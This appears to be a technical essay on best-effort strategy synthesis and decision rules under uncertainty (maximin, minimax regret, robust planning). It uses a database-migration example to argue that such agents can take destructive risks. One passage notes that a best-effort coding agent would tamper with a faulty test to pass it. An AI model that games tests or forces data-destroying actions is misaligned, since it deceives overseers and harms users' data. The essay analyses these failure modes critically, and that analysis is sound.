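Aminof and colleagues illustrate the test with an environment that can send a request in each round and an agent that then decides whether to issue a grant. Every request needs a grant in the same round or later, and the agent fails if a request arrives in the round directly after a grant. (The formula printed in the paper lets a later grant make up for this, but the paper's analysis only works if the failure is final.) The agent may assume only that if the environment sends no request in the first round but sends one in both the second and third, it will also send one in the fourth.

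The agent has no winning strategy. An environment that sends a request in every round satisfies the assumption. Every grant is then followed by a request, and if the agent withholds grants, the requests go unanswered. The environment could start doing this at any time, so no later history is winning either.

When it is the agent's turn, the history is therefore losing if a request has already directly followed a grant, and pending otherwise. If it is pending, the requests might soon stop, and the agent could then safely grant any outstanding requests.

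The assumption matters in the third round. If there was no request in the first round but there were requests in the second and third, the agent knows that another is coming in the fourth. Issuing a grant now would ensure failure, but the agent can still succeed if it waits, so a best-effort strategy must wait.

A strategy passes the test if it eventually answers every request and avoids that one grant. The paper presents these conditions as necessary too, but they are slightly too strict. For example, an agent could issue grants only in rounds without a request. It would never issue any against an environment that makes a request every round, but a round without a request always remains possible, so the agent's strategy is pending wherever the history is pending.

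If the fourth round brings no request, the environment has broken the assumption. No environment the agent considered possible leads to this history, so the test does not apply and the agent may do anything. Best effort under an assumption therefore has the same gap as ordinary synthesis had with the 101st plane, unless the designer adds a weaker assumption to fall back on, as in the layered approaches discussed later.

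### Computing a best-effort strategy

The algorithm by Aminof and colleagues combines a strategy that prepares for the worst with one that hopes for cooperation. For tasks that end after finitely many steps, it works as follows:

1. **Build automata.** An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a course of events step by step and can tell whether a formula is true of it. The program builds one for "the assumption is false", one for "if the assumption is true, the agent achieves the goal", and one for "the assumption is true and the agent achieves the goal". It runs all three side by side, and their combined states form the board for a game.
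2. **Solve the adversarial game.** The program finds every state from which the agent can make "if the assumption is true, the agent achieves the goal" come true, whatever the environment does. It records a suitable action for each.
3. **Keep the environment within the assumption.** The program finds the states from which the environment can still make sure that the assumption holds, and blocks the environment's moves that could lead out of them.
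4. **Solve the cooperative game.** On this restricted board, the program finds every state from which the agent and the environment could reach the goal together, and again records an action.
5. **Combine the strategies.** The agent uses the adversarial strategy wherever it has one and the cooperative strategy elsewhere. If neither gives an action, success is impossible and any action will do.

The backward computation from the first section solves both games, but for the cooperative game it adds a state as soon as some action leads to success for at least one response of the environment.

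In the database example, solving the adversarial game yields the states "migrated" and "lock cleared". Solving the cooperative game adds the starting state and "deadline reached, lock still holding". As a result, the combined strategy forces the migration at the deadline. The next section examines this outcome.

The agent switches to the adversarial strategy whenever it can, so it benefits from good luck. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) emphasizes that a best-effort strategy will achieve the goal if the environment's cooperation makes it achievable with certainty.

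Step 3 prevents a surprising kind of failure. Aminof and colleagues describe a captured droid that has to load boxes onto a ship and can lift at most 30 kilograms per step. Its captors will dismantle it if it stops loading while boxes remain, or if loading is unfinished when the ship has to leave. If the droid sees a certain friend, it will be rescued two steps later. Its goal is to avoid being dismantled before any rescue, so it should obviously keep loading.

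Suppose a program ignores step 3 and looks for a best-effort strategy for the formula "rules → goal". Consider an environment that starts with 40 kilograms of boxes. If the droid loads nothing in the first step, the environment breaks the rules and does not punish it. If the droid loads something, the environment signals that the ship is leaving and dismantles the droid. Loading nothing satisfies the formula because the rules are broken, but loading something does not. So no strategy that starts by loading dominates one that starts by doing nothing. The program could return a strategy that gets the droid dismantled in every environment that follows the rules.

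### What it costs

Best-effort synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, as is ordinary synthesis. In the worst case, computing time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formulas, and no algorithm can avoid this. For example, the function 2^(2ⁿ) rises from 65,536 at n = 4 to about 4.3 billion at n = 5. Before this result, the best known bound for best effort under assumptions involved four nested exponentials.

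Best-effort synthesis cannot be fundamentally easier than ordinary synthesis, because a best-effort program returns a winning strategy whenever one exists and so also solves the ordinary problem. It is not fundamentally harder either, because most of the computation goes into building the automata. Once these exist, a program can solve each game for finite tasks in time proportional to the size of the board.

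A designer therefore has little reason to run a program that only searches for winning strategies. A best-effort program needs about the same amount of computation in the worst case, and it returns a winning strategy if one exists and a useful one otherwise. The designer should still check whether the strategy is a winning one, since an unrealizable specification may contain a mistake, as with the coffee machine.

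In *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis*, De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023) measured the running times of their programs, because worst-case bounds give little information about ordinary running times. The programs are "symbolic", meaning they represent large sets of states by compact formulas instead of listing every state. In the test problem, the environment sends requests to increase a binary counter, and the agent grants or ignores them. The agent's goal is to set every bit to 1, and it may assume that the environment will at some point send at least K requests in a row.

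The three programs ran on a laptop with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, and none could handle counters with more than eight bits. Filling an eight-bit counter from zero takes 255 increments, and K was at most 10, so the agent depended heavily on the environment's cooperation. Two of the programs ran out of time on the eight-bit problems once K reached 8, but the fastest solved them all. It built separate automata for the assumption and the goal and reused them for all the games. It spent less than 10% of its time solving the cooperative game, the main extra work compared with ordinary synthesis. On some problems it was faster than programs for ordinary synthesis.

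In their study of planning problems, De Giacomo and colleagues used the fact that the description of the world is usually longer than the goal. If the program receives the world as a planning model instead of a formula, its running time is doubly exponential only in the size of the goal and singly exponential in the size of the model. In their example, a robot builds an arch out of blocks while a human can move the blocks around. The robot cannot guarantee an arch, because the human can always take it apart.

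On related tasks, where the robot had to line up objects, the general algorithm could handle one object and up to 6 locations. The specialized program could handle up to 1,000 locations with one object, but only 10 locations with six objects. It took 10–15% longer than a program that computed only the cooperative strategy. A program that computed only the adversarial strategy finished 20–25% sooner, but it returned no strategy because no task in the test had a winning one.

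These measurements support the claim that best effort adds little to the time synthesis takes. But each study used only one family of artificial problems, and synthesis itself was already too slow on problems of modest size.

### Dominant strategies

Some best-effort strategies come much closer to a guarantee than others. A dominant strategy is at least as good as every alternative in every possible environment. In *Reactive Synthesis of Dominant Strategies*, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin call an environment hopeless if every strategy fails in it, and show that a strategy is dominant exactly when it succeeds in every environment that is not hopeless. If an agent with a dominant strategy fails, no other strategy would have succeeded in that environment.

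For example, a robot vacuum can clean one of two rooms at each step. Before each step, dirt appears in one room or both, and the robot must clean any newly dirty room immediately. It has no winning strategy, because dirt may appear in both rooms at once. But the strategy "clean room A if it has just become dirty, otherwise clean room B" is dominant, because it fails only when dirt appears in both rooms at once, in which case every strategy fails.

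Every winning strategy is dominant, and every dominant strategy is best-effort. If a dominant strategy exists, then all best-effort strategies are dominant, by the same argument as for winning strategies. A program that finds a best-effort strategy will therefore find a dominant one whenever one exists. It can check whether the strategy is dominant by checking that, at each history where the agent has not already secured success, at most one action leaves success possible but uncertain. If two actions did, one environment could reward the first and punish the second, another could do the reverse, and no strategy would be best against both.

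This condition is stricter than it looks. The paper calls the robot's strategy dominant, but the strategy does not meet the paper's own condition, because the paper's version of the vacuum cleaner example also allows steps at which neither room becomes dirty. At such a step, the robot can clean either room, and a malicious owner might dirty both rooms next time only if the robot chooses room B. Cleaning room A would then have been better.

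In environments that don't respond to the robot's actions, the strategy does succeed whenever success is possible. Researchers have studied this weaker requirement under the names "remorse-free dominance" and "good-enough synthesis". A good-enough strategy achieves the goal for every fixed input sequence for which some sequence of actions would have achieved it. Despite the name, this has little to do with satisficing, since the agent does not settle for a lower standard. Aminof and colleagues consider the restriction to unresponsive environments severe. It seems reasonable for dust or weather, but not for a colleague or another program that reacts to the agent.

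According to Aminof and colleagues, Damm and Finkbeiner proved that a remorse-free dominant strategy exists exactly when there is a single weakest assumption under which the agent can win. The traveller at the fork has no dominant strategy, because neither road is at least as good as the other on both maps. There is also no single weakest assumption, because "map A is correct" and "map B is correct" would each be enough to guarantee success, but neither is weaker than the other.

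### When best effort does not choose

Both of the traveller's roads are best-effort, because each leads home on a map where the other does not. Both remain best-effort even if the traveller is 99% sure of map A, because the criterion does not use probabilities. Aminof and colleagues call the choice between two best-effort strategies "a gamble" unless the strategies are dominant. Dominant strategies all succeed in the same environments, so it makes no difference which one the agent uses.

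Best effort can also allow very little effort. De Giacomo and colleagues describe a run of their best-effort strategy in which the human helps the robot with the arch, the robot then does nothing for a turn, and the human responds by removing a block. The robot puts the block back and eventually finishes. Doing nothing was allowed because success was still possible afterwards. The label "pending" covers both a 99% and a 1% chance of success, so a best-effort agent may go from the first to the second without breaking any rule. Distinguishing between them requires a probabilistic version of the criterion.

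The set of best-effort strategies also depends on which environments the agent considers possible. Adding an environment can remove a strategy from the set, and adding another can restore it. Suppose that the north road leads home on maps A and C, and the south road on maps A and B. If only map A is possible, both roads are best-effort. If map B is also possible, only the south road is. If map C is possible as well, both are best-effort again. Dominant strategies are more stable in that a dominant strategy always remains dominant when environments are ruled out.

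## Can an agent that does its best still be reckless?

In the database example, the only best-effort strategy is Force, which is also the only strategy that can destroy data. These are the environments in which each strategy achieves the goal, F migrated:

Win(Stop) = ∅ ⊂ Win(Wait) = {1} ⊂ Win(Force) = {1, 2}

So Force dominates Wait, and Wait dominates Stop.

Wait fails the history-by-history test when the deadline arrives and the lock still holds. Forcing the migration at that point succeeds in environment 2 and fails in environment 3, so this history is pending. Under Wait, the agent reports failure and therefore fails in both environments, which makes Wait losing at a history where another strategy is pending. A best-effort strategy may never give up a success that is still possible, however unlikely. If forcing worked once in a million times and destroyed the data every other time, the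 agent would still have to force the migration.

An agent that follows this rule is reckless in Anthropic's sense, because it ignores a limit that any operator would take for granted. The agent is also reckless on the impossible coding tasks if its goal is only that the code passes its tests. Best effort then requires it to cheat by tampering with the faulty test, because an honest abort would rule out success.

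### Putting safety into the goal

The verdict stays the same if a designer adds protection of the data to the goal, making it F migrated ∧ G ¬destroyed ("the database is eventually migrated and data is never destroyed"). Force loses no data in environments 1 and 2, so it still succeeds in both. It fails in environment 3, but so do Wait and Stop, because neither migrates the database there.

A course of events either satisfies the whole of a yes-or-no goal or fails it, and failing both halves counts the same as failing one. An agent that reports failure has already failed the first half, so by this measure it gains nothing from satisfying the second.

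For the same reason, the best-effort criterion does not favor a safer strategy over a riskier one that succeeds in the same environments. If the agent could use a dry run to tell environments 2 and 3 apart, it would fail safely in environment 3. But it would succeed in the same two environments as Force, so both strategies would be best-effort and a synthesis program could return either.

Once success has become impossible, a best-effort strategy may do anything. Suppose forcing is not an option, and compare Wait with a strategy that waits just as long but deletes the data if the lock still holds at the deadline. Both succeed only in environment 1, so both are best-effort. No programmer would write the deleting strategy on purpose, but a synthesis program could produce it because the goal does not rule it out.

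One way to avoid this is to split the goal into several objectives, each with its own value, instead of treating it as a single formula. Cao and colleagues give the example of a robot with five equally valuable rooms to visit. One path always leads to Room 1. The other leads either to Rooms 2 and 3 or to Rooms 4 and 5, depending on the environment. "Max-guarantee" synthesis counts only the objectives that the robot can guarantee in advance, so it chooses the path to Room 1. "Max-observation" synthesis counts how much the robot achieves in the worst case, regardless of which objectives it achieves, so it chooses the other path and reaches two rooms.

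In the database example, "migrated" and "no data destroyed" would be separate objectives. Force guarantees neither, and in environment 3 it achieves neither. Wait and Stop both guarantee that the data survives, so the two methods rule out Force even if the designer values the migration far more than the data. They still allow Stop, because it achieves as much as Wait in the worst case. Finding these strategies is in the same complexity class as ordinary synthesis, so the extra detail adds little computation.

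### Grading the outcomes

A designer can also keep the best-effort criterion but compare strategies by payoff instead of by success. Force then has a higher payoff than Wait in environment 2 (10 against 0) and a lower one in environment 3 (−100 against 0), so neither dominates the other, though Wait still dominates Stop.

| Strategy | Payoffs in environments 1, 2 and 3 | Best-effort for "migrated" | Best-effort for "migrated and no data destroyed" | Best-effort on payoffs |
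|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10, 0, 0 | No | No | Yes |
| Force | 10, 10, −100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop | 0, 0, 0 | No | No | No |

This is an improvement, since the agent may now report failure at the deadline, but it may still force the migration. The probabilities make no difference, and neither does the size of the damage, as long as it is worse than a safe failure. Wait and Force would both remain best-effort with −1 or −1,000,000 in place of −100.

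Payoffs do solve the two smaller problems. The dry-run strategy, with payoffs of 10, 10 and 0, dominates both Wait and Force, so an agent would have to use it if it could. Wait now dominates the strategy that deletes data after failing. Best effort on payoffs therefore rules out harm only when it has no possible benefit. This is a weak restriction, because with enough thought someone can usually imagine an environment in which a drastic action helps.

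### Best effort when events have probabilities

Perhaps the criterion allows too much only because it leaves out probabilities. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *Beyond strong-cyclic* (2022), adapted it to environments that respond at random. The agent knows which events can follow each of its actions, though not necessarily how probable they are. The three labels now depend on the probability that the strategy succeeds, given the history so far:

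- winning if the probability is 1;
- losing if it is 0;
- pending if it is anything in between.

As before, a strategy is best-effort if it has the best available label at every history it can reach.

"Probability 1" is slightly weaker than "whatever happens". Someone who keeps tossing a fair coin will eventually get heads with probability 1, although an endless run of tails is conceivable. Using the weaker condition can make an agent safer. Suppose the database task had no deadline and the lock had at least a 1% chance of clearing every minute. The probability that it still holds after n minutes is at most 0.99ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so an agent that keeps waiting succeeds with probability 1. Forcing has some chance of failing, so it is no longer best-effort. Under the older definition, forcing was acceptable because the lock might hold forever, which made the history pending.

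With a deadline, this advantage disappears. Forcing the migration then has some chance of success and reporting failure has none, so the agent must force it.

Aminof and colleagues explain the idea with a casino example. Someone offers an agent money that it can only use to place one of two bets. Each bet might win, but neither is guaranteed to, and the agent doesn't know the probabilities or which bet is better. It can still see that refusing the money is pointless if its goal is to win, so a best-effort agent accepts the money and places either bet.

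They also prove that any strategy that maximizes the probability of success is best-effort. The proof uses the same repair as before. If σ is not best-effort, it can switch at some history h to a strategy σ′ with a better label, which raises its overall probability of success by

P(h) × [P(success | h, σ′) − P(success | h, σ)],

which is positive because both factors are. So σ did not maximize the probability of success.

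A best-effort strategy need not maximize the probability of success. In one counterexample, an agent chooses once between an action that succeeds with probability 7/10 and one that succeeds with probability 1/10. Both probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so both actions are pending and both are best-effort. An agent that knew these probabilities and chose the 1/10 action would meet the definition of doing its best, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of the phrase.

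### What the agent gets in return

An advantage of such a coarse definition is that mistakes about probabilities matter little. Under certain conditions, a strategy that is best-effort for one set of probabilities is also best-effort for every other set that makes the same events possible. A designer who doesn't know the probabilities can therefore assume, for instance, that all possible events are equally likely, and compute the strategy that maximizes the probability of success. That strategy may not be the best one for the true probabilities, but it will still be best-effort.

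No method could guarantee the same for maximization. If the true probabilities of the two actions were swapped, the other action would be best, so no single choice is best in both cases.

The result has three conditions. The strategy must need only finite memory, the events that can happen next must depend only on the current state and the agent's action, and the probabilities of possible events must stay above some fixed minimum. For example, an agent that keeps retrying an action with a 1/3 chance of success will eventually succeed with probability 1. But if the chance falls to 1/9 on the second attempt, 1/27 on the third and so on, the agent has only about a 44% chance of ever succeeding.

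In the database example, this robustness also has a drawback. Under the original probabilities, Force migrates the database 95% of the time and destroys data 5% of the time. Suppose the designer swapped the probabilities of environments 2 and 3, whose true values are 0.05 and 0.35. Force then destroys data 35% of the time but is still best-effort, so the criterion is unaffected by an error in the probability of destroying data, the number that matters most for safety.

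*Stochastic Best-Effort Strategies for Borel Goals* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) starts from dominance instead of labels. It compares strategies' chances of success under every set of probabilities the agent considers possible. For goals in temporal logic and strategies with finite memory, its definition agrees with the earlier one if the agent knows only which probabilities are zero. In the casino, for example, the first bet might win 90% of the time and the second 10%, or the reverse, so neither bet dominates the other.

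The two definitions differ when the agent knows the probabilities. It then considers only one set of probabilities possible, so a strategy is undominated exactly when it maximizes the probability of success. This correctly excludes the 1/10 action, but a best-effort strategy may no longer exist. In an example from the 2022 paper, an agent can act at once and succeed with probability 1/3, or wait one step to raise that to 2/5, two steps to raise it to 3/7, and so on. The probability keeps rising toward 1/2 but never reaches it, so no waiting time is best, as with the button and the light in another room.

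Knowing the probabilities does not make the database agent any safer, because its recklessness comes from having a yes-or-no goal. Force succeeds whenever Wait does and also in environment 2, so whenever environment 2 is possible, Force is more likely to succeed, by exactly the probability of environment 2. Aminof and colleagues take the agent's payoff to be the probability that it achieves the goal, so the payoff does not depend on what happens when the agent fails.

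### Costs and excessive optimism

Many tasks also involve costs, such as the energy a robot uses. *Beyond Winning Strategies* (Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian, 2024) studies games in which an agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest cost, and failing to reach it counts as an infinite cost. The paper applies dominance to these costs and calls the undominated strategies "admissible".

A best-effort agent with a yes-or-no goal always takes a guarantee of success when one exists, but it may not when costs matter too. In a small game from Muvvala and colleagues, the agent can take a route that guarantees arrival at a cost of at most 10. Another route costs only 1 if the environment cooperates, but the environment can also keep the agent going in circles forever. The guaranteed route does not dominate the risky one, because it always costs more than 1. Both are best-effort, so the agent may give up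 certain success for the chance of a lower cost. Muvvala and colleagues call such strategies overly optimistic.

They also prove that these strategies may need memory, because the right action can depend on how the agent reached its present position. Suppose a traveller at a junction can take a bus, for a total cost of 12, or try a shortcut through a gate, for a total of 5 if the gate is open and 25 if it is closed. Neither choice dominates the other. But suppose the traveller had earlier turned down a taxi that would certainly have got home for 10. Taking the taxi dominates refusing it and then taking the bus, which costs 12. Nothing dominates refusing the taxi and trying the shortcut, which might cost only 5. A best-effort traveller who has refused the taxi must therefore risk the gate, while one who never saw a taxi may take the bus.

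Muvvala and colleagues propose "admissible winning strategies" as a remedy. These are best-effort strategies that also guarantee success from every history where some strategy can. In the small game, an admissible winning strategy takes the guaranteed route and keeps the cost down where it can without losing the guarantee. The paper proves that such strategies always exist, though they too may need memory.

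In their gridworld example, a robot and another agent take turns moving. The robot must reach a goal cell while avoiding the other agent, neither may enter the lava, and each of the robot's moves uses one unit of energy. A short route works only if the other agent cooperates, while a detour guarantees success but needs a budget of 12 units. With a budget of 5, the robot can only try the short route, so it cannot guarantee success. With 12, an admissible winning strategy commits to the detour, while an ordinary best-effort strategy may still try the short route.

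From a different starting position, the robot can guarantee success by going north. An ordinary best-effort strategy based on costs may send it north or west, and going west gives up the guarantee. An admissible winning strategy sends it north, then along a shorter path if the other agent stays out of the way. A best-effort strategy with a yes-or-no goal also keeps the guarantee, but it ignores costs, so it allows the longer path even when the shorter one is clear.

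Another of their examples, with a robot arm, is closer to the question of safety. The robot can finish its task by putting a box on a spot that only it can reach, or by arranging that box and a second one in an area it shares with a person, where moving boxes takes less energy. The first box must never end up on one particular spot in the shared area. No best-effort strategy puts it there directly, but an ordinary one may put it elsewhere in the shared area to save energy, and from then on the person can make the robot violate the task. An admissible winning strategy uses the private spot, which always completes the task without breaking the rule.

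So the remedy stops an agent from risking a violation to save effort when it has a safe way to finish. At the deadline, the database agent has no strategy that guarantees a migration, so the extra requirement does not apply. Failure also has infinite cost whether or not the data survives, so Force still dominates Wait. Muvvala and colleagues leave more cautious versions to future work and suggest strategies that minimize regret as one possibility.

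Infinite costs cause a similar problem in planning with known probabilities. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) considers tasks in which the agent cannot be sure of avoiding a dead end, a situation from which it can no longer reach the goal. If a dead end has infinite cost, every strategy has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't be used to compare them. The paper's solution is to maximize the probability of success first, and to use costs only to choose between strategies with equal probabilities. It counts only the costs of runs that reach the goal. The database agent would therefore choose Force over Wait without taking into account the data it might destroy.

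The same paper describes a version with a finite penalty for failure, in which the agent gives up once the expected cost of reaching the goal is at least as large as the penalty. Suppose the database agent's penalty for a safe failure is 10 and the cost of destroying data is 100. If the lock still holds at the deadline, the chance that forcing destroys data is 0.05/0.40, or 12.5%, so the expected damage alone is 12.5. This exceeds the penalty, so the agent would report failure. But someone has to decide how bad failure is compared with the damage, and best effort was supposed to make that kind of judgment unnecessary.

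### What best effort was meant to do

Defenders of best effort can reply that the criterion was not meant to address any of this. Aminof and colleagues wanted to keep an agent from doing anything that would "needlessly prevent" success when nobody has supplied probabilities or utilities. Bloem and colleagues describe best-effort strategies as a way to improve the chances of full success in a friendly environment, and contrast them with robust synthesis, which tries to do as well as possible in the worst environment. On this view, a designer who cares about the data should say so in the goal, and it is unfair to blame the criterion for ignoring harms that the goal leaves out.

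The reply works for best effort on payoffs, where the criterion removes Stop, which fails needlessly, and leaves the choice between Wait and Force to a further rule. It is less convincing for yes-or-no goals, the kind for which researchers developed the synthesis methods. With such a goal, best effort ranks Force, the reckless strategy, above Wait, so Wait is eliminated before a further rule can choose it. The designer cannot fix this by describing the harm more fully in the same formula, as the example of "migrated and no data destroyed" showed.

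Researchers have begun to recommend best effort for practical systems. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) uses it to define what an agent should do within a company's processes, whether alone or with other agents. It represents each agent's goal as a set of acceptable courses of events, so the goal is again either met or not met. An agent that handled invoices or orders this way would have no reason to prefer a harmless failure to an expensive one.

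However, the order in which a designer applies the requirements can change the result. If safety limits come first, the designer discards every strategy that might destroy data, which leaves Wait and Stop. Wait dominates Stop, so Wait is the only best-effort strategy left. The agent then migrates the database if the lock clears in time and reports failure if it does not.

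## When should an agent plan for the worst case?

An agent using maximin chooses the strategy whose worst outcome is best, which lets it distinguish a harmless failure from a disaster. In the database example, this is enough to exclude Force.

### A game against nature

The mathematician Abraham Wald developed worst-case planning for statistics. A statistician has to choose a rule for drawing conclusions from data without knowing what process generates the data, and a rule that fits the process badly causes a loss. Schneeweiss (2005) writes in *Abraham Wald* that a 1939 paper by Wald already contained loss functions, minimax solutions and admissibility, though not always under those names.

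Wald treated the problem as a game in which the statistician picks the rule, nature picks the process, and one side's loss is the other's gain. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, proved that a rule with the smallest worst-case loss exists under rather weak conditions. With payoffs u(σ, ε) instead of losses, the agent looks for the strategy σ that achieves

max over σ of min over ε of u(σ, ε).

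The inner minimum is the strategy's security level, the payoff it guarantees.

Tossing a coin can sometimes raise the security level. The traveller at the fork gets home on only one of the two maps by either road, so each road guarantees nothing. A fair coin gets the traveller home with probability 1/2 on both maps, and maximin therefore recommends it. (This works only if the coin cannot influence which map is correct. An opponent who saw it land and then chose the map would always win.)

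### Maximin and the locked database

Flipping coins doesn't help the database agent if its goal is simply to migrate the database. Every strategy fails in environment 3, so all of them have the same worst result and maximin ranks them equally. In *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, Sniedovich says such a problem has no solution because no option meets the requirement in every scenario.

With payoffs, the worst outcomes are 0 for Wait, 0 for Stop and −100 for Force. Maximin excludes Force but leaves Wait and Stop tied, because it compares only worst outcomes and so doesn't count the 10 that Wait earns when the lock clears. Excluding dominated strategies as well breaks the tie, since Wait dominates Stop. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, calls this combination Maximin+. Best effort on payoffs excluded Stop but left Force, which Maximin excludes.

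One extra column can undo this. Suppose that in environment 4 the disks fail and the data is lost whatever the agent does, for a payoff of −100. All three strategies then have a worst payoff of −100. Dominance still excludes Stop, but the agent may again choose Force.

Telling the agent to ignore environments in which its choice makes no difference doesn't help when the choice makes a very small difference. Suppose the agent loses 200 points in the disk failure under Wait and Stop but 199 under Force, perhaps because Force saves one file. An agent using maximin would then choose Force to save one point, even though it may lose 100 in environment 3.

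### What maximin assumes

Why would anyone accept a rule that looks only at the worst outcome? Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared decision criteria by the axioms they satisfy. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, list the ones that lead to maximin:

- **Ordering:** the agent can rank all strategies consistently.
- **Symmetry:** the labels of strategies and environments don't matter.
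- **Domination:** a strategy that does better in every environment is better.
- **Continuity:** a ranking that holds for payoffs arbitrarily close to the actual ones also holds for the actual ones.
- **Row adjunction:** making another strategy available does not change the ranking of the existing ones.
- **Column duplication:** listing an environment twice changes nothing.
- **Convexity:** choosing at random between two equally good strategies is at least as good as choosing either.

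If the same payoffs are possible in every environment, maximin is the only criterion that satisfies all seven.

Column duplication excludes the natural alternative of treating all environments as equally likely. Under that method, Wait averages 3.3 and Force −26.7 in the original table. But if we split environment 2 into 20 versions that differ only in which process holds the lock, Force averages (10 + 200 − 100)/22 = 5 and Wait only 10/22, or about 0.45, although nothing about the problem has changed. As Maskin (1979) notes, many different lists of states can describe the same world.

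The less obvious part of the proof shows that a strategy's best outcome doesn't affect how good the strategy is. Earlier steps show that only the highest and lowest payoffs can matter. Take a strategy that gives a payoff of 1 in one of n environments and 0 in the rest. By symmetry, it is as good as the strategies that give the 1 in some other environment. Choosing among all n strategies at random gives an average payoff of 1/n in every environment, and by convexity this is at least as good as the original strategy. Since n can be as large as we like, a guaranteed payoff very close to 0 is at least as good as a strategy that might give 1. By continuity, a guaranteed payoff of 0 is also at least as good.

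Puppe and Schlag found a gap in this argument that helps with unavoidable disasters. If every payoff in some bad environments is lower than every payoff in the others, an agent can ignore the bad environments and apply maximin to the rest without violating any of Milnor's axioms. If environment 4 always had a payoff of −200, the agent could ignore it and exclude Force as before. This does not work when the payoff is −100, because environment 3 can also have a payoff of −100.

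In *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, Brafman and Tennenholtz asked when an observer can describe an agent's choices as maximin for some assignment of values. Their main condition is closure under union, which means that if the agent takes the same action when it considers one set of environments possible and when it considers another set possible, it also takes that action when it considers all of them possible.

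This can be a problem when the two sets overlap. In their example, Alex likes only Swiss chocolate and finds an unmarked bar. Alex would eat it if it had to be Swiss or American, and also if it had to be Swiss or French. Closure under union then requires Alex to eat it if it could be any of the three. Suppose Swiss chocolate is worth 3 to Alex, any other kind is worth −2, and all the possible countries are equally likely. The average is 0.5 with two countries but −0.33 with three. Someone who cared about averages would therefore not eat the bar in the third case, but closure under union ignores how the unfavorable possibilities add up.

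In *On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory*, Brafman and Tennenholtz need a second condition when there are more than two actions. The agent must rank bad outcomes consistently across environments. They give the example of someone who minds jogging in warm weather more than skiing in the rain, and skiing in the rain more than walking in the snow. When unsure whether it will be warm or snowy, this person should prefer walking to jogging.

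Alex is not very cautious, but this behavior fits maximin if missing a Swiss bar is the worst possible outcome. Similarly, an agent that forces the migration whenever it might work follows maximin if it considers a missed migration worse than lost data. So maximin protects the data only if the designer has given data loss a lower payoff than a missed migration.

### Minimax regret

A strategy's regret in an environment is the difference between its payoff there and the best payoff any available strategy would have had. An agent using minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, chooses the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. In the database example, the best payoffs in the three environments are 10, 10 and 0.

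| Strategy | Regret in environment 1 | Regret in environment 2 | Regret in environment 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Force | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Stop | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Like maximin, minimax regret rules out Force and needs dominance to break the tie in favor of Wait. But the unavoidable disk failure no longer causes trouble, because a loss that no strategy would have prevented adds no regret. Regret also counts missed opportunities. If forcing could lose at most 1 point instead of 100, maximin would still rule out Force, but minimax regret would choose it, because its largest regret would be 1, compared with 10 for Wait.

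Regret has a known flaw, which is that it depends on which other strategies are available, even ones the agent would never use. Suppose the agent could also try to rebuild the whole system around the locked database. This would have a payoff of 120 in environment 2 and −200 in the others. Its largest regret is 210, so the agent rejects it. But the best payoff in environment 2 is now 120, which raises the largest regret of Wait and Stop to 120 and that of Force to 110. Adding the rebuild option therefore makes the agent switch from Wait to Force, even though it ranks rebuilding below both.

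Minimax regret violates what Milnor calls row adjunction, the condition that adding a strategy must not change how the existing ones are ranked. Puppe and Schlag explain that it satisfies a weaker version, which applies only when the added strategy is not the only best one in any environment. That version doesn't cover this example, because rebuilding is the only best strategy in environment 2. The violation is a serious weakness for a designer, since an agent with more tools has more drastic options, and merely having them could make it less careful.

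### When the probabilities lie in a range

Between knowing the probabilities and knowing nothing, there is a common middle case that Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls bounded uncertainty: the agent knows that a probability lies between two limits but not where. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior*, characterized a rule that suits it. The agent keeps a set C of probability estimates, computes each strategy's average payoff under every estimate, and judges the strategy by the lowest average:

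J(σ) = min over P in C of the average payoff of σ under P.

If C contains every possible estimate, this is plain maximin. If it contains only one, it is expected utility.

Suppose the lock clears with probability 0.60, and the chance p of environment 3 lies between 1% and 10%. Environment 2 has the remaining probability, 0.40 − p. Force has an average payoff of

0.60 × 10 + (0.40 − p) × 10 − 100p = 10 − 110p,

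which is 8.9 at 1% and −1 at 10%. Wait averages 6 and Stop 0 whatever p is. The lowest averages are therefore 6 for Wait, 0 for Stop and −1 for Force, and the agent chooses Wait without needing a tie-break. If the range were 1% to 3%, Force's lowest average would be 6.7 and the agent would force the migration. Unlike plain maximin, this rule lets it take a risk that is small enough under every estimate.

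Robust planning applies the same idea to tasks with many steps. The agent has a set of possible transition probabilities for each state and action, and works backwards from the end of the task:

V(s) = max over actions a of min over P of Σ P(s′) V(s′).

If the lock is still in place at the deadline, the chance that forcing it destroys data is between 2.5% (0.01/0.40) and 25% (0.10/0.40). In the worst case, forcing it has an expected value of 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 100 = −17.5, so the agent reports failure.

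Robust planning can also be too cautious. In *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026) describe a drone that can fly close to some trees or keep a safe distance. A planner that considers only averages can miss that one gust of wind would wreck the drone near the trees, but a planner that always assumes the worst possible wind may unnecessarily rule out efficient paths. They propose counting how many disturbances it takes to push the probability of success below the required level, and preferring strategies with a high count. Robust satisficing, discussed later, measures how wrong the estimates can be before the result is no longer good enough.

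### Too much caution

Plain maximin would prevent the database agent from forcing the migration even if forcing destroyed data only once in a billion attempts. If someone points out that an ordinary migration could also corrupt the data, the worst payoff for Wait becomes −100 too, and maximin recommends Stop. An agent can think of a similar risk in almost any task, so maximin could keep it from doing anything at all.

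According to Sunstein, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's answer is to consider only realistic outcomes. In Gardiner's example, one option leads to either winning $100 or getting shot, and the other leads to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. If we know nothing about the probabilities, the second seems clearly better. However, Sunstein points out that dismissing an outcome as unrealistic already requires a rough judgment of its probability.

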